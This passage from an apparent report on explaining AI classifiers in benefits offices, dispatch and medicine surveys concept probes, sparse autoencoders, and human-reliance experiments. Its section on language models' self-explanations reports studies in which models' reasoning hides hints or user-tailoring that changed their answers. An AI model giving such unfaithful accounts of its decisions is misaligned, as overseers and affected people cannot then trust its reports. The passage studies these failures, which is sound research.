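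In a medical test, a model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This was consistent with the model's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted the model to give the aneurysm less weight. A developer can use this global explanation, but it doesn't explain why a particular patient received grade 1.

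According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), the method is still mostly a research tool in pathology, and its results depend heavily on the example pictures.

### Correlations in the auditor's data

Probes and concept vectors can make a model appear faulty because of a correlation in the auditor's data. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without a certain microscope-lens artefact. They audited it with pictures in which the artefact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. The classifier could not have learned to rely on the artefact, yet the probe's score for the artefact rose to as much as 12% of the total importance, and the concept vectors also gave false alarms.

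Their alternative, ICON, calculates how much of the variation in a layer each labelled concept and the diagnosis account for when considered together. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artefact. When two concepts are correlated, some of the variation could be attributed to either, much as the benefits formula's 30 shared points could be attributed to the move or the late report. ICON attributes it to the stronger concept, which reduces false alarms but might hide a weaker concept that the model uses.

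Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. The probe pointed to sex and several health-related concepts, while ICON pointed mainly to sex. When they retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were no longer correlated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. This drop supports the ICON result and is stronger evidence than either method's scores.

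ICON can't find a concept that nobody has labelled. In a model that estimated age from brain scans, about 22% of the variation in the output remained unexplained, which could mean that a concept was missing or that the model encoded one non-linearly.

### Predicting named concepts first

Developers can also build the concepts into the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, from a knee X-ray, and then to grade arthritis from those predictions alone. If the model predicts a bone spur because of a flaw in the image, a radiologist who notices can correct that value and get a new grade.

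The bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network on the knees, with an average error of 0.418 grades against 0.441. On a task with 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%. Training a bottleneck model also requires people to label the concepts in thousands of cases.

A concept bottleneck could suit dispatch better than most explanations. If the screen showed "unconscious: yes; breathing normally: no", the dispatcher could ask the caller about breathing and correct the second value if it was wrong.

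This works only if each value represents just the concept it is named after. A network may give "bone spur" a value of 0.71 for some patients and 0.74 for others, with the difference encoding information unrelated to bone spurs. Researchers call this leakage. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), leakage can occur even when the concepts are predicted accurately.

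One test for leakage is to shuffle the concepts, which should reduce the model's accuracy to chance. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a new design showed no sign of leakage in such tests, but an existing one leaked strongly. Low leakage scores can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no measured leakage predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

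Developers can limit leakage by rounding each concept to yes or no, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary, because real lists of concepts are incomplete and a strict bottleneck then loses accuracy. On this view, leakage is benign if the model still responds properly when experts correct its concepts. This is a reasonable defence of the model's usefulness, but a patient whose grade depended on leaked information would still receive an incomplete list of reasons.

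### Features that nobody chose in advance

Probes and concept vectors require someone to think of the property first. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. People or language models then name each feature by examining the inputs that activate it.

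Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features improve probes of language models. Across 113 datasets, adding them to five ordinary methods slightly reduced average performance, and they did not consistently help when training data were scarce or unbalanced. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase almost perfectly in English (an AUC of 0.99) but did poorly on French translations (0.64). A feature labelled "not breathing" might likewise fail for callers who speak another language.

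Comparison with a weak baseline can make autoencoder features look better than they are. When Kantamneni and colleagues let autoencoder probes use a whole text and ordinary probes only its last token, the autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of datasets. When both could use the whole text, that share fell to 8.7%. The autoencoder features revealed that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop, but an ordinary probe led to the same discovery.

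Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warned that a feature can predict an outcome well even if the original model does not use it. Even editing the activations may not show whether the model uses the feature. In one case they discuss, an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

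### Who can use the results?

Developers and auditors can use these methods to learn what a model encodes and to choose which faults to test for. They need access to the activations and a set of labelled cases, which a vendor may refuse to provide. The medical studies described here worked with stored images, and none of the studies tested a classifier in use at a welfare office or dispatch centre.

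A caller whose ambulance came late would learn little from hearing that the model encodes accents, and a dispatcher has no time to examine layer activations during a call. But if an audit finds that the model misses cardiac arrests more often when the caller has a certain accent, the service can teach dispatchers about this in training.

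## Can a language model explain its own classifications?

Probing requires access to a network's activations, but anyone can ask a language model for its reasons and get an answer in plain words. A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. Offices use these models to triage messages, sort claims and summarise case files. An office writes instructions in ordinary language, attaches the case, and asks the model for a label with a short reason.

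Nevada's employment agency, for example, has bought a Google tool for appeals about unemployment benefits. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reviews the evidence from the hearing, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which a human referee must sign. Britain's Home Office uses a model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The summaries don't assign the claims a label, but they affect which of the applicant's statements an official notices.

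### Reasons before the label and reasons after it

Suppose the benefits office replaces its formula with a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a label. The model generates the label from text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the label, but it doesn't have to. Researchers test whether it does by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that an early study of this kind found that the effect varied a lot between tasks.

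If the office asks for a reason after the model has labelled a file, that reason can't have affected the label. The model generates text that fits the file and the label, and it might do this just as fluently if a clerk had changed the label by hand. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, because the model generates them the same way it generates predictions and has no separate information about how it made those predictions.

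### Adding a cue

The most common test of faithfulness adds a cue to the case, much as Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital's tag to X-rays. In the benefits office, the cue might be the sentence "A senior caseworker thinks this claim is false." The researcher runs the model with and without the cue, and checks whether the label changed and whether the explanation mentions the cue. For Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, a faithful explanation mentions the cue if, and only if, the cue changed the label:

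| | Explanation mentions the cue | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the label | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Cue did not change the label | Unfaithful | Faithful |

They score a model by the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose the sentence changes the label in 20 of 100 cases, and the explanation mentions it in 15 of those 20 and in 10 of the other 80. The correlation is

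(15 × 70 − 5 × 10) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 25 × 75) = 0.58

A perfect score is 1. Mentioning every cue, or none, scores 0.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for written reasoning in 2023. They added cues, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, to difficult problems for language models. The cues shifted the answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions, including a user's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

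Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was lowest (35.5%) when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

These percentages are rough because they depend on how the reasoning is judged. Young used a language model as the judge, and a second method gave 82.6% for the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Chen's figure, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on 30 models, could not reproduce Chen's results for DeepSeek-R1 either. It found that an older judge model rated the same reasoning as much less faithful than a newer one did.

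That replication covers several 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such hints any more, but all 30 models tested still switched to a wrong answer on some questions because of a hint. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often, and their visible reasoning rarely mentioned the hint. However, their developer releases only a summary of the reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned it.

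A claimant would normally see only the final answer, not the reasoning. Young searched both for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the office copied its letters from that model's final answers, the letters would omit influences recorded in the office's own logs.

### Cues in the case file

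In a real office, a cue is more likely to be in the file than in the instructions. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with cues about what the user would like to hear, such as a liberal or a conservative answer. They put the same cue either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. They also compared a plain summary of the user's views with raw emails and notes from which the model had to infer those views.

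When their answers followed the cue, all 15 models were less likely to mention in their reasoning a decision to tailor the answer if the cue came from the tool rather than the message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Such decisions also appeared in the reasoning less often with raw material than with a summary. Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and message for only seven of them. A caseworker's hostile remark in an old email might therefore influence a classification without appearing in the reasoning.

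*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticises cue tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a hint might make the model reconsider an option, and the reasoning might then correctly report what counted in that option's favour. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation. But if the hint were a caseworker's opinion and it changed the outcome, a claimant would still want to know.

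Training can improve a model's explanations of its answers. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models for mentioning a cue exactly when it had changed their answer. The correlation between a cue's being mentioned and its having changed the answer rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly or not at all to a different kind of cue, so an office could not assume that training on known influences would reveal unknown ones.

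### Asking what would change the label

A researcher can also ask the model for a counterfactual explanation of its own label and then test it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) does this by having a model label a text, make the smallest edit that should change the label, and then label the edited text. Across ten older models, each doubling in size raised the share of edits that changed the label by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify the key evidence first made its explanations more plausible, in that the edits were more like those people would make, but less faithful, in that the edits were less likely to change the label.

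The benefits office could test the model's explanation for a single claim. If the stated reason is that the income report was late, the office can change the date and run the claim again. If the label changes, lateness made a difference, though as with any counterfactual, other facts may have mattered too.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether supplying a fact that a model had cited as missing would change its choice. Small models chose between options in a quiz and gave a reason for rejecting one, for instance that its profile gave no date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this led the model to choose the rejected option more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not statistically reliable for three other models, or for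 the first three when they had six options instead of four. For these models, at least, a stated reason was weak evidence of what would change the choice.

### Predicting other cases

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for yes-or-no classifications, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted how each model would classify a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

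gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about their own behaviour that an outside observer lacks, and it counts against the view that their explanations are entirely made up.

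But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the victims' sex mattered.

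### Reasons that look official

Public bodies generally have a duty to give reasons. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes it as a duty to state the legal grounds and how they apply to the facts, so that the person can understand and contest the decision. A language model can easily produce such a text for either outcome, with findings, a rule and a conclusion in the right order. When officials wrote reasons themselves, a well-organised letter was at least some evidence that somebody had worked through the file, but a generated letter does not provide that evidence.

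The timing of the reasons also matters legally. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that American courts judge an agency's action by the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it adds later. If the benefits office asked its model for reasons only after the claimant appealed, it would be adding new reasons, even if they fitted the file well. To avoid this, the office would at least have to store the reasons the model generated with the label.

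A Nevada official told Route Fifty that the state's AI tool drafts an unemployment appeal decision in two minutes and the referee spends another three to five checking it (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025). An agency spokesperson later put the review at 10 to 30 minutes. The referee attended the hearing, which is a safeguard. But once the referee signs, the reasons count as the referee's own, and a reviewing court cannot substitute its judgment for the referee's, according to Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy and Risk* (2024). The court would then defer to a judgment that the referee may have formed only by finding nothing wrong with the draft.

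People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

### Checking the reasons against the file

Written reasons can be useful even if they don't describe what caused the label. Suppose the office writes, "Your income report was due on 7 March and reached us on 14 March, and our rules allow us to check late reports." The claimant can check both dates and the rule without knowing anything about the model. If the dates and the rule are correct, the letter may justify the investigation.

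Checking a model's stated reasons against the file requires references to the file. *EviGen* (2026) describes a system that writes clinical rationales and gives each reason an exact quotation and a reference to the patient's record. Software then flags any quotation that does not appear in the record. Errors about what a file contains can be common. In Rastogi's experiment, about 32% of the specific complaints were that a profile lacked something it contained.

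The asylum summaries tested in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) had no references to the interview transcript. Specialists withdrew 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete before officials saw them. The summaries saved 23 minutes per case on average, but some officials said they saved little time because the references were missing. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), the Home Office extended the summary tool to full use in April 2026. In a parliamentary answer that month, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the minister said officials must still read all the evidence.

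Checking a model's quotations against the record doesn't reveal evidence that the model left out, so reviewers have to look for it. They also have to confirm that the cited rule exists and applies. In tests, Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents, though the agency says it has fixed both problems. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the right to a fair hearing as including a decision that addresses the parties' arguments. A reviewer could therefore list the claimant's arguments and check whether the decision answers each one.

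A correct reason can still mislead a claimant about what to do. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 models explain refusals under explicit rules, including American benefit rules. One model told a family that its assets were too high for public housing. This was true, but owning a suitable home also disqualified the family, so reducing its assets would not have helped. The strongest models avoided this mistake in 92–99% of refusals with several reasons, but most did worse when there were four or more independent reasons. A judge model that checked only whether the reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation. Since the rules were explicit, an office could calculate all the grounds for refusal directly and use the model only to word the letter.

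Even a thorough check of one file can miss unequal treatment. Suppose two claimants each report their income a week late. The model flags one "because the report was late" and clears the other "because the delay was short". Both reasons are true and the rules permit both outcomes, but the model may have treated the claimants differently because of their names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for attributes that affect a model's hiring, loan and university admission decisions but that its reasoning seldom mentions. The benefits office could run a simple version by swapping the names on many past claims and counting how many labels change.

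## Do people decide better when they are given explanations?

Swapping the names on past claims tests the model, but in most offices a person still makes the final decision. To test whether an explanation helps that person, researchers have to compare people who see the model's answer and an explanation with people who see only the answer. If the comparison group saw neither, researchers could not separate the explanation's effect from the answer's.

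### Doctors and heatmaps

A randomised experiment in 13 American states tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each participant judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model so that it made systematic errors. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps as explanations of the predictions.

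Without the model, they were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the model added or took away.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps may have added a little to the ordinary model's benefit, but the 95% confidence intervals for the gains without them (0.5 to 5.2 points) and with them (2.0 to 6.9) overlap a lot. With the biased model, the heatmaps' estimated benefit was 2.3 points (−2.7 to 7.2), so they may have done nothing. Clinicians who saw them still did about nine points worse than with no model. Recent regulatory guidance had called for explanations as a protection against model errors, but the heatmaps provided very little protection here.

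*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The further gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant, and when heatmaps led surgeons to change their answers, 31% of the changes were mistakes.

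Across the review, 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions reported an improvement. The neurosurgeon study is one of the 23 because accuracy rose by 6 points overall, but 5.2 of those points came from the prediction. Most of the 51 studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of them at high risk of bias.

Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's errors, and only two found that they did. In another, ten clinicians went along with the model 86% of the time across all the explanation formats, which the researchers interpreted as uncritical acceptance. In a larger experiment outside the main review, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numbers. The researchers had designed these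 explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation algorithm can't account for the result.

More detailed explanations can make decisions worse. When 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, they did worse than with no explanation.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. They saw X-rays of arms and hands, then a heatmap, and later an AI model's diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The model performed badly on realistic images and was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the model was wrong. It also failed to improve students' accuracy on X-rays that showed an injury or disease. Participants trusted the model less by the end, which was sensible given its record.

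### More agreement or better judgement?

A person can improve by telling good advice from bad, or simply by agreeing more often with an adviser that is usually right. In a yes-or-no task, the two are easy to separate:

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × O

Here, *a* is the share of cases in which the advice is right, *F* is the share of right advice that people follow, and *O* is the share of wrong advice that they override.

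Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a dealer. They received advice from a language model that was right about 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw the model's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the technical data alone, and half saw written explanations.

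| What participants saw | Followed right advice (of a possible 75%) | Overrode wrong advice (of a possible 25%) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 50.8% | 10.9% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice, explained | 53.9% | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall advice and separate conclusions | 54.1% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and separate conclusions, explained | 58.0% | 8.9% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in appropriate reliance, because they count every correct decision as appropriate. But the whole gain came from participants following correct advice more often, and they did not get better at overriding wrong advice. A participant who had agreed with the model every time would have scored 75%, well above any of the four groups.

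Whether this kind of gain carries over to another office depends on how good the advice is there. Suppose an explanation makes people follow 5 percentage points more of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy then changes by

5 × a − 5 × (1 − a) = 5 × (2a − 1)

With advice that is right 75% of the time, this is a gain of 2.5 points. In the benefits office, only a quarter of flagged claims involve an overpayment. If caseworkers took a flag as advice to treat the claim as wrong, the same explanation would lead to a loss of 2.5 points on the flagged claims.

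*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise in agreement with the model without any gain in accuracy. Half of the 320 online participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a course. They saw either a language model's prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Accuracy hardly differed between the four groups, but people followed the model significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none.

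In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the model was wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction were fairly good at relying on it less when it was wrong, and the explanations seem to have weakened that ability. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive, which used exaggerated language, did not raise agreement as much as neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

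Explanations can also change how sure people are without changing how often they are right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap.

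| | Right answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but barely changed their confidence, while the explanation raised their confidence but barely changed their accuracy. If a supervisor had asked them whether the explanations helped, they might well have said yes.

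Stricter measures of appropriate reliance use only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. One is how often people switch to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and the other is how often they keep their own answer when only they were right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, about half of them with this approach. The approach requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which an office may not have time for.

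### What the averages hide

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that help from AI improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no further effect. A later meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Mishra and colleagues cite, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. People may still have done better with AI than without it. But when the model is more accurate than the person, involving the person lowers accuracy on average, and explanations have mostly failed to prevent this.

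Explanations may still matter when their average effect is near zero, because the average could combine helpful explanations with harmful ones, or good effects on some cases with bad effects on others.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares explained advice with a procedure in which a person and the model judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Across 16 datasets from experiments with explained advice, covering 1,423 people, the procedure was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to the model's advice, while the procedure raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. A hospital would have to weigh the cost of a second person for disputed cases against the cost of producing explanations and training staff to read them.

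### When explanations have helped

The clearest success comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right about six of the ten.

| What participants saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
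| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations got better at both following and correcting the AI. Their accuracy exceeded the AI's 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 48.5% and 72.5% is large.

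A likely reason is that people could check the explanation against the question. If the explanation claimed that a rule excluded an answer, they could read the rule on the screen. In the visual puzzles, they had to go back to the panels and work out the pattern again to check a written claim. This can't be the whole reason, though, because people could check the experts' explanations in the same way, and those helped much less.

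In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people to test how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects reliance on it. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for getting the maze right. People who accept bad advice may therefore be deciding that checking it isn't worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis draw a similar conclusion from their review. An office could act on it by making the evidence easier to reach or by giving caseworkers fewer files.

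An explanation also has to contain something useful that the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because readers could already see most of what the explanations pointed out. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they missed. A caseworker might miss a conflict between two databases, for example, but highlighting a late date at the top of the form would add nothing.

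Expertise can affect how much explanations help. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment on predicting reoffending in which feature contributions worked best for people who knew something about the subject, presumably because they could recognise a strange reason. But experts may have less to gain. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), He, Ying and colleagues gave doctors a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the main factors behind each one. Junior doctors chose doses more accurately with the system and senior doctors hardly changed, but both groups became more confident.

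Some designs make people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", such as making people commit to their own answer first, among the methods that have improved appropriate reliance. In the medical review, the two designs that protected clinicians from errors worked in a similar way. One showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap and raised the accuracy of 16 readers from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other showed ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis.

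Ud Din and colleagues may be too optimistic in concluding that explanations by example are more promising than heatmaps. Their strongest study of examples compared counterfactual images with heatmaps and LIME, but its 118 participants were not medical experts, and the reported advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction. Raees and Papangelis list example-based explanations among the methods with no effect on appropriate reliance. In a stock-trading experiment described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, people who saw a confident AI followed its mistakes more often when given examples than when given features or rules. Making people compare the case with alternatives may matter more than the examples themselves.

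### When there is little time

Most of these experiments gave people plenty of time. Mishra and colleagues made participants look at each car for at least 20 seconds, which is about as long as the head start that the Copenhagen classifier gave its dispatchers.

In 2024, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues used logic puzzles to compare forms of AI help with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed which forms helped most, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from people who did not. An explanation that works in an unhurried experiment therefore also needs to be tested at the speed of the real job.

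Reading an explanation takes time even when it doesn't improve the decision. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people who saw extremely persuasive explanations took much longer to respond than other participants. Timing began only after the full text had appeared, so the real delay was even longer.

A displayed probability is quicker to read than a paragraph. In the second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which had 100 participants, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw written explanations corrected 16.2%. The differences between the groups just missed statistical significance (P = .055), and the logic questions gave the opposite result, so these findings only justify comparing the two formats in an emergency service.

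The medical review includes one trial in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received a model's predictions with heatmaps while they interpreted chest X-rays for Covid-19. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. They may have been too busy to look, or they may have had better evidence from the patient. In an eye-tracking study that the review also cites, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

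### Child-welfare screeners and other officials

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to score calls about possible child abuse or neglect. Call screeners see the score and decide whether to recommend an investigation. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that screeners had been less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

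The screeners did this without an explanation of the score. They could judge the risk themselves from the caller's account and the family's records. Because the study examined real decisions, it is more convincing than most experiments with online volunteers, but it can't show whether an explanation would have helped the screeners catch more errors. Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's workers in 2022 and found that the workers knew little about how the model worked and tried to guess what had raised a score. A list of the factors the model used would at least have prevented some wrong guesses.

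Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 civil servants in the Netherlands advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. The officials were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In an earlier round, 904 members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whichever source it came from. The civil servants showed no such pattern, perhaps because a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had just made them more alert to it. The researchers did not test explanations, but these could increase reliance on stereotypes if they supplied a respectable reason for a conclusion the official already favoured.

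Marijn Janssen and colleagues compared kinds of advice in a simulated government task. Their results suggested that explainable rules, together with experience, helped people spot an algorithm's wrong suggestions, though even experienced participants missed some. There is still little evidence from real offices, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people.

### The person who loses

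A decision subject uses an explanation to decide whether to accept the outcome or challenge it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives the results on seven-point scales:

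| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The last row suggests that most of the effect did not come from people checking their own case. People can't use a general account of how the AI works to find out whether it made a mistake about them, yet that account lowered their intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the recommendation itself. In the study, feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust.

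Respect matters in its own right, and a court that explains its decisions treats people better than one that doesn't. But people may feel respected by an explanation that tells them nothing. In a small experiment in 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people advice about food with a real explanation, an empty one or none, and the empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. The Dublin study would be stronger evidence that its explanations were adequate if it had included an empty explanation for comparison.

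The study also did not compare sound rulings with mistaken ones, and whether a fall in appeals is good or bad depends on who stops appealing. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal if they were given no explanation. That makes 50 appeals, 10 of them from people who should have won.

| | Appeals against sound rulings | Appeals against mistaken rulings | All appeals |
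|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50 |
| Persuasive explanation | 28 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 35 |
| Informative explanation | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 32 |

The persuasive explanation discourages everyone equally, so three fewer mistakes reach the appeal court. The informative one shows most people that the ruling was sound and shows most of the others what went wrong, so six more mistakes reach the court. Both reduce the total number of appeals by about the same amount. A court would have to review a sample of cases that nobody appealed to find out which kind of explanation it was sending.

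## Should an interpretable model replace the opaque one?

If people could follow a court's classifier, the court would not need a separate method to explain it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should therefore build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

### Rudin's argument

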